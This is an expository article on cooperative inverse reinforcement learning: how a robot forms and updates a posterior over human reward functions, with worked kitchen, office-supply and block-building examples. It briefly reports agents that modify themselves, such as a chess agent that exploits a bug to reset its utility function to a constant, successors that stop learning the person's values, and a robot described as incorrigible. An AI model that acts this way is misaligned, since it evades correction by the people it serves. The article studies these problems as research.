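# Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning and preserving a posterior over human values through self-modification

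## Background: learning a reward function from behaviour

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of an AI system that works for a person without knowing at the outset what the person wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the model, in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what earns it. The robot holds a probability distribution over what the human might value and revises it as it watches the human act. Statisticians call the revised distribution a posterior. Separate research studies agents that can rewrite their own programs or build other agents. This research bears on CIRL because a robot that is uncertain about human values may no longer be uncertain after it rewrites itself, or may be uncertain in a different way.

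### Rewards and policies

A reward function gives a number to each action an agent can take in each situation, and higher numbers are better. It is part of a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of an agent that acts step by step in a world whose state it can observe. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP by four parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s, a, s′) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function R(s, a). The Markov property means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state.

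An agent usually acts for more than one step, so its designers need a way to add up rewards over time. They usually use the expected discounted reward, which is the average value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Kaelbling and colleagues also interpret γ as the probability that the agent's run continues after each step, so that the expected discounted reward equals the total reward the agent can expect before its run ends. An optimal policy maximises this expected sum.

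Suppose a vacuum robot looks after one room, which is either dirty or clean. The robot can vacuum, wait, or tip its dirt back onto the floor. All three actions always work, the room starts dirty, and γ is 0.9. Suppose first that the reward function gives 1 each time the robot sucks up dirt. A robot that cleans once and then waits gets a total of 1. A robot that alternates forever between cleaning and tipping the dirt out gets 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + …, or about 5.26, and no policy does better. Now suppose the reward function instead gives 1 for every step that begins with a clean floor. Cleaning once and waiting gets 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …, or 9, while the tipping policy gets about 4.74. Changing only the reward function therefore changes which behaviour is best.

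Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the dirt-tipping robot from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, and King Midas's golden touch, to illustrate what they call the value alignment problem. An autonomous system's values should match those of the people around it, so that its actions produce as much value as possible for them. People are bad at stating their objectives, and a capable optimiser will pursue the objective as stated.

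The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised this worry long before it had a name. He had already seen machines learn to beat their programmers at checkers. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) warned that people who start a machine they cannot stop had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire", because the machine may act so fast and so irrevocably that nobody has the information to step in before it has finished. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner is bankrupted by unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The CIRL paper opens with a shortened version of the warning that leaves out the clause about speed. That clause also matters for self-modification, since a change that a system makes to itself can be just as quick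 and as hard to reverse.

### Inferring the reward from what people do

If people cannot write down the right reward function, a machine may be able to infer it from their behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to do this by searching for a reward function that would make the observed behaviour optimal, or nearly so. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for a good policy. Russell posed the IRL problem in 1998, and Ng and Russell (2000) gave three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

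Driving, the running example in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018), shows why IRL is useful in practice. An engineer could reward a car for matching the speed of the traffic as it merges onto a motorway. But a good merge also depends on how much room the car leaves in front and behind, and somebody has to tune the weight of each such consideration by trial and error. Recordings of human drivers already contain these trade-offs. In the survey's best-known case, researchers used IRL to learn an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features of helicopter flight, then trained a remote-controlled helicopter on the learned reward until it could fly advanced manoeuvres. Arora and Doshi also repeat Russell's argument for learning the reward rather than copying the actions, because a copied policy may fail after a small change in the environment, while the reward function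 usually still applies.

Behaviour rarely identifies a single reward function, though. In the vacuum example, a person might clean the dirty room once and then sit down. If she behaves optimally, IRL can rule out the reward for sucking up dirt, because she could have earned more by tipping the dirt out and sucking it up again. Her behaviour fits the clean-floor reward, but it also fits that reward doubled and a reward function that is zero everywhere. No behaviour can rule out the zero reward function, because every policy is optimal under it.

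Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and dealt with it heuristically, by choosing the reward function that most sharply separates the observed policy from other policies. Researchers still face it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) adds constraints and a selection rule to keep its solver from returning a useless answer such as a constant reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out exactly how much ambiguity remains under each of the common assumptions about how people choose their actions.

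The ambiguity is harmless for some purposes. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that its algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert, measured by the expert's unknown reward, even if it never recovers that reward. This is good enough for a robot that does the expert's job in the expert's surroundings, but less reassuring for a robot with different abilities or in a new place, where two reward functions that fit every demonstration equally well can lead to different actions.

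In the simplest plan, the robot learns the human's reward function and then acts on it as its own. This plan has two flaws even if the robot's inference is perfect. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the first one obvious. A person's behaviour in the morning often reveals a desire for coffee, and a robot that adopted the person's reward function would want coffee itself instead of bringing it to the person. Their remedy is to give the robot the fixed objective of maximising reward for the human, and to let only its information about that reward change. Much of what follows depends on this separation between the robot's objective and its beliefs.

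The second flaw, which is harder to fix, is that IRL assumes the person does the task efficiently, as if no robot were present. Efficient behaviour is a poor way to teach, because someone who makes a quick cup of coffee never shows the robot where the spare coffee is, or what to do when the pot has stood too long on the hot plate. Someone who wanted the robot to learn would stop to explain these things. The robot might also ask what the button with the steam symbol does, or try to make a cup under supervision, even if it turned out badly. The standard IRL framework doesn't allow for any of this, since its learner only watches. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore recast the problem as a cooperative game in which both the person and the robot act.

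### Keeping several hypotheses at once

When several reward functions fit the evidence, a robot can keep them all and assign a probability to each. The reward parameter θ determines the person's reward function, and the value space Θ is the set of values of θ that the robot considers possible. For example, if the only possibilities are that the person wants tea or that the person wants coffee, Θ has two members.

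From past mornings the robot gives tea a probability of 0.4 and coffee 0.6. These are its prior probabilities, or its prior. It then sees the person fill the kettle. To learn from this it needs to know how likely the action is under each hypothesis, and those figures come from a human model, an assumption about how people with given wants behave. Say that a tea drinker fills the kettle nine times in ten, and a coffee drinker, who usually uses the machine, three times in ten. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the matching likelihood and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

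P(tea | kettle) = (0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.36 / 0.54 = 2/3.

The posterior probability is two-thirds for tea and one-third for coffee. The calculation is quicker in odds form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) sets out. The prior odds of tea against coffee are 2 to 3. The kettle is three times as likely under tea as under coffee, so the posterior odds are 6 to 3, or 2 to 1.

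Next the person opens a cupboard that holds both the tea and the coffee. If both kinds of drinker are equally likely to do that, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the belief stays at two-thirds. This is the ambiguity of IRL again. If behaviour is equally likely under two reward functions, the robot can't use it to tell them apart, however much it sees. Teaching helps because the person can choose an action whose likelihood ratio is far from 1, such as holding up the box of tea bags.

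The robot still has to decide what to do while it is uncertain. An MDP cannot model this situation because an agent in an MDP sees the whole state. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent receives observations that depend on the state but may not reveal it. It acts on a belief, which is a probability distribution over possible states.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a corridor of four squares. The third square is the goal and the other three look identical. A robot can try to move east or west. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise sends the robot the opposite way, and a robot that runs into the end of the corridor stays where it is. At first the robot gives each of the three non-goal squares a probability of one third. It moves east and does not see the goal, so the probabilities for squares one, two and four become 0.10, 0.45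 and 0.45. After it moves east again and still does not see the goal, they become 0.10, 0.164 and 0.736. The robot has observed only that it is not at the goal, yet it can be fairly confident that it is at the eastern end, because from square two it would probably have reached the goal by now.

Two properties of beliefs carry over to human values. First, a correctly computed belief contains everything in the past that is relevant to the present state, so the robot can forget the rest of its history without loss. Second, the single most probable state is a poor substitute for the belief. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that a lost agent may do best to ask for directions or look at a map, and an agent that remembers only its best guess cannot tell that it is lost. If we treat θ as a hidden part of the state, the robot in the kitchen has a belief about what the person wants in the same sense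 that the robot in the corridor has a belief about where it is.

### Systems that change themselves

In all these models, the robot's actions affect the world but not its own program. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, consider this unrealistic for an agent that is part of the world it acts on. Such an agent can in principle damage or reprogram itself, and it is more likely to discover how as it becomes more intelligent. Self-modification is any action by which an agent changes its own future policy, goals, beliefs or code.

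Self-modification takes many forms. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design, can rewrite any part of its source code once it has proved that the rewrite will raise its expected utility. A humanoid robot might plug itself into a terminal to patch its software. Everitt and colleagues also include a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer, because the accident changes how the rover will act from then on. In another of their examples, a chess-playing agent finds a bug in its text interface and submits a command instead of a move. The command resets its utility function, which scores its results, to a constant 1, so the agent no longer has a reason to play chess.

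Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification in this framework. Everitt and colleagues define a policy as a rule that takes in the agent's whole history, so a learning program whose choices shift with experience still follows one policy. By the same reasoning, the robot in the kitchen does not modify itself when its probability for tea rises from 0.4 to two-thirds. It would modify itself if it deleted coffee from its list of hypotheses or replaced the figure of three in ten in its human model.

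An agent can also affect what happens later by building a new system. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) discusses subagents that an AI system might create to help with its task, such as copies of its own source code on other machines. From here on, "successor" means whatever acts after the change, whether it is a rewritten version of the old system or a new one. The review treats getting a system to work towards the right goals and getting it to keep pursuing the goals it was designed with as separate problems, but a system that is still learning its goal has both at once.

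The second problem is easy to state for a system with a fixed goal. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, a transcript of a 2008 lecture, argued that such a system will take great care over any change to itself, because a successor with a subtly different goal could act badly, by the present goal's standard, for the whole of the future. One can compare the system's goal before and after a change, but a robot that is still learning has no finished goal to compare. Suppose the kitchen robot believes with two-thirds probability that the person wants tea, and builds a successor that always serves tea. The two might act the same that morning. If the person reached for the coffee tin the next day, the old robot would revise its belief, but the successor would keep serving tea. By the old robot's own estimate, there was a one-in-three chance that the successor would serve the wrong drink permanently.

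Hadfield-Menell and colleagues close their paper by returning to Wiener. Rather than put a specific purpose into the machine, they hope for machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along". Convergence takes time, and a self-modification can cut it short. One question is whether a robot of the kind they describe, once it can rewrite itself or build a successor, will pass on the same belief about θ, the same way of updating it on new evidence, and the disposition to act on it. Another is whether anyone could compute such a belief, or check that it had survived, when Θ is as rich as human values are. The 2016 paper does not cover self-modification, so any answer has to combine its model with separate work on value learning and self-modifying agents.

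## The CIRL game between a human and a robot

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the CIRL game as a two-player Markov game with identical payoffs, which is roughly an MDP with two agents acting in it instead of one. Later papers often call it an assistance game. It has these parts:

- S, the set of world states. In the kitchen, a state might record whether the kettle is full and what is in the cup.
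- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions open to the human and to the robot. The two sets can differ.
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), the probability that the next state is s′, given the current state and both players' actions.
- Θ, the value space, which contains every possible reward parameter θ.
- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the reward that both players receive. It depends on the state, on both actions and on θ.
- P₀(s₀, θ), a probability distribution over the starting state and the reward parameter.
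- γ, the discount factor.

Play begins with a random draw of the starting state and θ from P₀. Only the human sees θ. At each step both players observe the state and choose their actions. Each then sees what the other did, both receive the reward, and the next state is drawn using the probabilities in T. Suppose θ represents a preference for tea, and the kettle starts empty. The human fills the kettle. The robot doesn't know which drink she wants, so it fetches a cup, which she will need either way. Nobody has a drink yet, so the reward is 0. Having seen her fill the kettle, the robot now thinks tea is more likely, and the next step starts with a full kettle and a cup on the counter.

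The reward measures how well the robot is doing, but the robot cannot use it as evidence about θ. The robot's policy can depend on the history of states and actions, which does not include rewards. The human's policy can depend on the same history and on θ. If the robot could observe the reward after each step, it could often work out θ without paying attention to the human.

The value of a pair of policies is its average discounted reward over draws from P₀, and an optimal pair has the highest value. The reward function need not include a term for teaching or learning. The human and the robot share the reward, and a better-informed robot will earn more of it, so the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with a 2014 model by Fern and others, in which the person is part of the environment and so has no incentive to teach.

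### What each player knows

The reward parameter θ is static, so evidence from the first morning and the hundredth bears on the same θ, and the robot cannot represent a person who stops liking tea. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, relax this assumption by studying a game with many rounds, each with its own θ, though the whole sequence of preferences is still fixed before play begins. They prove fundamental limits on learning to assist well if later preferences can depend on earlier rounds, as they might if the robot's service shaped the person's tastes.

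The human also knows θ from the start. Hadfield-Menell's (2021) doctoral thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates why this matters. Every morning a person drinks either tea or coffee. Her preferred drink is worth 1 to her and the other 0, and making the drink herself reduces that value by 0.1. If she knows her preference, the robot should see what she makes on the first day and make that drink every day afterwards. If she doesn't know it yet, her first choice is only a guess, and a robot that copies it forever will give her an average of 0.5 a day. Left alone, she could learn her preference and get 0.9 a day. The robot does better if it first serves her a drink, so that she can find out what she likes, and then watches what she makes.

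Both players know the prior P₀, which the human needs in order to teach well. One reviewer of the CIRL paper for the machine-learning conference NIPS (2016) found the shared prior strange, asked whether the human doesn't simply choose θ, and suggested reading P₀ as just the robot's prior. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) points out that when both players know P₀, either can compute the robot's current belief under a given human policy, so the human knows what the robot still has wrong.

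She could not do this if the robot had seen things that she had not, so it matters that both players observe the state and each other's actions. θ is the only private information in the game, which allows Hadfield-Menell and colleagues to reduce the search for an optimal pair of policies to a POMDP.

### Paperclips and staples

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" illustrates the game with an apprenticeship example. The human and the robot take turns in a learning phase, and then the robot acts alone in a deployment phase. In this example, each phase lasts for a single action. The human wants office supplies, and θ, a number between 0 and 1, is her relative preference for paperclips. A batch of p paperclips and q staples is worth θp + (1 − θ)q to her. The robot starts with a uniform prior over θ. The human goes first and can make two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The robot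 can then make 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips.

Suppose the human behaves as an expert working alone and takes whichever action gives the most reward on her own turn. Two staples are worth 2(1 − θ), two paperclips are worth 2θ, and one of each is worth 1 whatever θ is. So she makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if θ is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5 all three options tie, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have her make one of each.

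A best response is a policy that earns the most given the other player's fixed policy. If the robot responds to this expert and sees her make two staples, it can infer that θ is below 0.5. It will get no more evidence, so it does best to act on the mean of the remaining possibilities, which is 0.25. At that value, 90 staples are worth 67.5 and 50 of each item are worth 50, so it makes 90 staples. By the same reasoning, it makes 90 paperclips if it sees her make two paperclips. If it sees her make one of each, it infers that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, which are worth 50, while 90 of either item would be worth only 45.

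Once the human takes this response into account, she is choosing between much larger totals:

| Human makes | Robot then makes | Together | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92 staples | 92(1 − θ) |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 of each | 51 |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92 paperclips | 92θ |

Making one of each beats making two staples when 51 > 92(1 − θ), or θ > 41/92 (about 0.446). It beats making two paperclips when 51 > 92θ, or θ < 51/92 (about 0.554). The human should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between those values, whereas the expert does so only when θ is 0.5.

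If θ = 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02, so the human gives up 0.02 on her own turn by making one paperclip and one staple. The robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50, instead of 90 staples, worth 45.9. The robot has no reason to change its policy when she starts teaching in this way, because it now infers from one of each that θ lies in a range centred on 0.5, and 50 of each is still its best choice. The two policies are therefore best responses to each other.

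The example proves Theorem 3 of the 2016 paper: in some apprenticeship games, if the robot plays its best response to an expert, the human's best response to that robot is not to act as an expert. The gain from teaching is small in this game because the expert and the teaching human behave differently for only about 11 per cent of the values of θ. The total reward, averaged over the uniform prior, is 69 for the expert and her robot and about 69.27 for the teaching human and her robot.

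In this example, the result arises because the human and the robot have different actions. If the human could choose from the robot's three batches, she would pick the one she wanted from the robot, and the robot could copy her. But copying is not enough when two players have the same actions and need to use them in different places.

### Expert and instructive demonstrations

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested a case of this kind in simulation. In the first half of the game, the human navigates a grid while the robot watches. In the second half, the robot starts from a random square and navigates by itself. A square's reward is a weighted sum of features, each measuring how close the square is to a fixed point. Both players know where the points are, but only the human knows the weights, θ. The robot learns by maximum-entropy IRL, a standard method that treats the human as a noisy expert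 who is more likely to take paths that earn more reward.

The simulated expert takes the path with the most reward. The instructive human takes a path that approximates the best response to the robot's learning method. To find it, a program first computes φ_θ, the feature totals that the robot would expect to see on average from someone with the true θ. It then picks the path τ that maximises

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²,

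where φ(τ) stands for the feature totals along the path. The first term is the reward earned during the demonstration. The second is a penalty for paths whose features would mislead the robot, and η sets the balance between the two. In one illustrated run, the expert goes straight to the best square and stays there, so the robot learns where the highest reward is and little else. The instructive path visits both areas of high reward, and the robot infers a much better map.

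The experiment compared the two policies on the same 500 random reward parameters, with either three or ten features. The main measure was regret, the reward that the robot loses by acting on its estimate of θ instead of the true value. The second measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the paths that the inferred and true rewards make likely, and the third was the distance between the two sets of rewards themselves. Hadfield-Menell gives the figures in his thesis, where lower is better throughout:

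| Measure | Expert, 3 features | Instructive, 3 features | Expert, 10 features | Instructive, 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 11.3 | 0.2 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| KL divergence | 5.53 | 0.1 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Distance between rewards | 9.7 | 1.0 | 15.3 | 13.3 |

The instructive human did significantly better on every measure. With ten features, regret fell by almost three-quarters, but the distance between the rewards fell by only about an eighth. Teaching helped the robot act well much more than it helped it recover θ.

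A follow-up experiment varied how close to optimal the robot expects the human to be, and regret was lowest for a middle setting. A robot learns nothing from a demonstration if it expects random behaviour. It is also hard to teach if it expects optimal behaviour, because many values of θ then predict exactly the same path and the human can't signal which one is hers.

The humans in these experiments were programs, and one reviewer wanted real data before accepting that CIRL works in practice. Another wondered whether the expert did badly only because she gave a single demonstration. That worry seems fair, since an expert who started from several squares would have shown the robot more of the grid.

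### Two players without a shared plan

The instructive human can teach well because she knows how the robot will interpret her, and an optimal policy pair assumes this knowledge. Such a pair is the best the two players can do if they can coordinate perfectly before the human sees θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state that computing the pair is not the same as solving the game, because a real robot has to deal with a person who may not follow her policy. Computing both policies centrally assumes that designers can program the human as well as the robot. The researchers call this "clearly infeasible in reality", although they think the result might help to train people as better teachers. They left open how two independent players could arrive at policies that are best responses to each other.

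Even two perfectly rational players may fail to coordinate, because a game can have several good pairs of strategies. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) describes a human who can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. Using the blue button to ask for the blue object seems natural, but the opposite convention works just as well if both players follow it.

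The figures above show that the office-supply game also has a second convention, in which the robot takes two staples to mean "make 50 of each" and one of each to mean "make 90 staples", while two paperclips keep their usual meaning. The human's best response is to make one of each when she mainly wants staples and two staples when she wants a mixture, which makes the robot's interpretation correct. This pair earns about 69.03 on average, slightly more than the expert and her robot. The players can do worse if they follow different conventions. If a person with θ = 0.2 follows the first convention and her robot follows the second, she makes two staples expecting 90 more and gets 50 of each. The total is worth 51.6 to her instead of 73.6. A successor that inherited the old robot's belief about θ but interpreted actions by a different convention could make the same mistake.

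Players can also get stuck in a poor pair of policies. Hadfield-Menell proves this in his thesis with a robot that will meet lava only after the learning phase is over. The person is equally likely to want the robot to enter the lava or avoid it, and she can demonstrate several equally good paths. If she picks one at random, the robot learns nothing about lava, and as long as the robot ignores which path she picked, she has no reason to choose more carefully. Each is doing the best it can given the other's policy. They would both do better if one path meant "enter" and another meant "avoid", but they have no way to agree on which path should mean which.

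When the policies do match, the gain can be large. Fisac and colleagues simulated a cooking game in which the robot must work out which of four recipes the human has in mind. The simulated human usually, but not always, picked the better action. The team cooked the right meal 97 per cent of the time when she taught and the robot interpreted her actions as teaching, but only 46 per cent of the time when she acted as an expert and the robot assumed she was doing so.

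Real people may not teach in the way that the robot expects. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, call a human literal if she just does the task and pedagogic if she is teaching, and they call a robot literal or pedagogic according to which kind of human it assumes. They prove that in any game with a shared payoff, a literal robot with a pedagogic human does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal human. The proof compares both mismatches with the case where the human and robot are both literal. A human paired with a literal robot switches to teaching only if it does no harm, so the first mismatch is at least as good as the literal pair. A literal robot is already the best response to a literal human, so replacing it with a pedagogic one can't improve the payoff.

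They then used demonstrations from 60 people, who walked through a grid of coloured tiles, some of which deducted points. Some participants knew that a learner would watch them and that its score would be added to their bonus. Even with these participants, the literal robot inferred the reward function at least as accurately as the pedagogic one, though the difference was not significant. This is consistent with Theorem 3, in which the robot is literal and only the human teaches, but it suggests that designers should be careful about building a robot that relies on people to teach as its model assumes.

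We can avoid choosing a convention by fixing a policy for the human and looking only for the robot's best response to it, which *AssistanceZero* (2025) defines as the assistant policy with the highest expected joint return. The result is only as good as the assumed human policy. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show how assuming the human is an expert can fail, using an example in which a person and a robot are building one of two block structures. At one point, the first structure needs a block at the side, while the second can take the next block either at the side or on top. An expert who wants the second structure chooses between the two positions at random, so a side block is only twice as likely under the first structure as under the second. If the robot initially gave the second structure a probability above two-thirds, it will still favour that structure after seeing a side block, and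 a person who wants the first can do nothing to stop it from building the wrong one.

A robot that expects teaching would infer from a block placed on the side that the human wants the first structure, because anyone who wanted the second would have put the block on top. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that for a special class of games, one round of best responses starting from the expert policy reaches an optimal pair of policies.

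Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let the human and the robot learn to coordinate over many rounds instead of restricting the game in this way. The two players' average reward per round is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, minus a shortfall that shrinks towards zero. This guarantee holds only if the human follows a learning algorithm of her own. The robot also sees the reward after every round, which the robot in the 2016 game does not.

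## How the robot forms a posterior over reward functions

The Bayesian update from the kitchen example has the same form in any CIRL game. If the robot's current belief is b and the human takes action a in state s, its new belief is

b′(θ) = π(a | s, θ) b(θ) / Σ π(a | s, θ′) b(θ′),

where π(a | s, θ) is the human model and the sum runs over every θ′ in Θ. The new belief then serves as the prior for the next action.

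In the kitchen example, the human model was just two numbers. Nobody could write down such numbers for every situation a robot might meet, so the robot needs a rule for calculating them from θ. The simplest rule, that people always take the best action, fails because it gives every mistake a probability of zero. If a tea drinker absent-mindedly switched on the coffee machine, the robot would assign zero probability to that person preferring tea, and Bayes' rule can never raise a probability from zero.

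### Allowing for mistakes

Most work on CIRL therefore assumes that people are Boltzmann-rational, which means that better actions are likelier but any action is possible:

π(a | s, θ) = exp(βQ(s, a; θ)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′; θ)).

Here Q(s, a; θ) is the total discounted reward the human can expect if she takes action a now and acts well afterwards, and the sum runs over all her available actions. The rationality coefficient β controls how often she makes mistakes. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best action. Fisac and colleagues describe the rule as a well-established model of human decisions in psychology and econometrics.

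Suppose that filling the kettle is worth 1 to a tea drinker and starting the coffee machine is worth 0. To a coffee drinker the machine is worth 1, and the kettle is worth 0.6 because she can use it to make instant coffee. The robot's prior for tea is 0.4, as before. Its belief after one action depends heavily on β:

| β | Tea drinker fills kettle | Coffee drinker fills kettle | Belief in tea after kettle | Belief in tea after machine |
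|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.005 |

For example, at β = 5 the robot's belief after the kettle observation is (0.4 × 0.993) / (0.4 × 0.993 + 0.6 × 0.12), or 0.85. A β of about 2.2 gives roughly the earlier likelihoods of nine in ten and three in ten.

A robot that assumes a high β learns quickly, but a single human mistake can badly mislead it. At β = 5, it expects a tea drinker to start the machine by mistake about once in 150 times. If tea drinkers actually do so one time in ten, then after seeing the machine start, the robot should assign a probability of about 0.09 to the human preferring tea, but it assigns 0.005.

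The value of β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards. If we double every reward and halve β, every number in the table stays the same.

### Two standard methods

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) is an early example of this kind of inference. The learner sees a list of states and the actions an expert took in them. It assumes the expert's policy never changes, so it can multiply the likelihoods of the separate actions. Each likelihood grows exponentially with the action's value, and the parameter that corresponds to β measures confidence in the expert.

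The method also needs a prior. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for a learner that knows nothing about the rewards. A Gaussian or Laplacian prior, which peaks at zero, makes more sense if most states probably have negligible rewards. For a task with a goal, they propose a distribution with one peak at low rewards and another at high ones. They also build a prior for adventure games, in which similar situations tend to have similar rewards. For example, once the player has the treasure, it no longer matters whether the door is locked.

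Older methods contain priors too. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that Ng and Russell preferred reward functions with small values, which pushes the reward to zero in all but a few states. Ramachandran and Amir prove that Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known.

Ramachandran and Amir compared the two methods on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states. One of their simulated experts had not finished learning its task, and the other looked only a fixed number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method recovered the rewards much more accurately and produced better policies. This is encouraging because the short-sighted expert did not follow the exponential rule, so the method worked even though its model of the human was wrong.

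Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the exponential rule to whole paths. If f is the list of feature totals along a path, such as the miles of motorway and the number of left turns, then in a world without chance the probability of the path is

P(path | θ) = exp(θ·f) / Z(θ),

where Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Among all the distributions that match the feature totals in the data, this one has the highest entropy, so it adds no preference between paths that the data do not support.

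The two human models can assign different probabilities to equally good options. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B. At the first junction, a driver can take route 3 or a road that later splits into routes 1 and 2. If she chooses one action at a time, she is equally likely to go either way at each junction, so route 3 has a probability of 50 per cent and the others have 25 per cent each. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. Two robots with the same prior but different human models could therefore watch the same drive and reach different beliefs about her reward function.

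Ziebart and colleagues tested both models on about 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. They trained each model on a fifth of the usable trips and used it to predict the routes of the rest from their starting points and destinations. The maximum-entropy model's most likely route matched at least 90 per cent of the real route's distance on 53 per cent of trips. The action-by-action model did so on 50 per cent, a small but statistically significant difference.

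As published, the maximum-entropy method returns the single θ that makes the observed paths most likely, not a posterior. The robot can get a posterior by putting the same path probabilities into Bayes' rule. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat both methods as variations on the case where the expert works alone. In CIRL terms, each method computes what the robot should believe if the human follows one fixed, noisy policy.

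### How much rationality to assume

The office-supply game helps to explain why Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot was easiest to teach when it expected a moderately rational human. Suppose the human makes two staples, and the robot wants to know whether θ is 0.1, a strong preference for staples, or 0.45, a slight one. A Boltzmann-rational human who considers only her own turn makes two staples with these probabilities:

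| β | If θ = 0.1 | If θ = 0.45 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 2 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.15 |
| Infinite | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At β = 0 she ignores her preferences, so the robot learns nothing about them from her actions. With infinite β, she makes two staples for every θ below 0.5, so the robot cannot tell a strong preference from a slight one. At values in between, someone who only slightly prefers staples will often make something else by mistake, so two staples are evidence of a stronger preference.

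The navigation experiment varied only the robot's expectations, so it shows which assumption makes a robot easiest to teach but does not measure how rational people are.

### Literal and pragmatic inference

All the likelihoods so far are the ones a literal robot uses. A pedagogic robot (Milli and Dragan's term; others call it pragmatic) expects the human to teach it, so in its model of the human, the value of an action depends on the robot's own belief as well as on the state and θ.

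This makes the model circular, because the value of an action depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the robot's interpretation depends on the action's value under each θ. Fisac and colleagues work backwards from the end of the game and find a fixed point for each step, meaning a set of values and interpretations that are consistent with each other.

In one cooking game, the human wants soup but the robot initially believes she wants salad. Whether the robot is literal or pragmatic, she acts the same way and waits on her second turn. The literal robot learns too little from this, and the team fails to make soup. The pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, so it switches to soup.

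The success rates of 46 and 97 per cent in the game with four recipes were for β = 5. The other settings show how much the advantage of teaching depends on the human's rationality:

| Human | Success with literal robot | Success with pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

A very erratic human gets little help from either robot. But at β = 2.5, the pragmatic team does about as well as the literal team does with a perfectly rational human.

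### A limit on what a literal robot can learn

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac calculate how much one action can change a literal robot's belief. Their block-building game starts with one block stacked on another. The human adds a block, and then the robot adds one. The first structure needs both new blocks at the side, while the second needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

Let b be the robot's prior probability for the first structure. A side block is twice as likely from an expert who wants the first structure as from one who wants the second, so after seeing one the literal robot's belief in the first structure is

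b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b).

This is an upper limit, which the robot's belief approaches as it assumes a more rational human. With a lower β, the robot expects people who want the first structure to make mistakes too, so the side block is weaker evidence. More generally, if k actions are best under the true goal, and all of them are among the m actions that are best under a rival goal, then the belief in the true goal cannot rise above mb / (mb + k(1 − b)).

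The literal robot builds the first structure only if its belief passes one half. Since 2b / (1 + b) exceeds ½ only when the prior b exceeds 1/3, a robot with a lower prior always builds the second structure. If the human puts her block at the side, the robot puts its own on top, and vice versa. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac therefore call this robot incorrigible, or impossible to correct, in the short term.

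The ceiling applies to a single observation. If the human could face the same choice repeatedly, each side block would double the odds on the first structure. A robot that gave this structure a prior of 0.01 would need to see seven side blocks to consider it more likely than not, but the game ends long before then.

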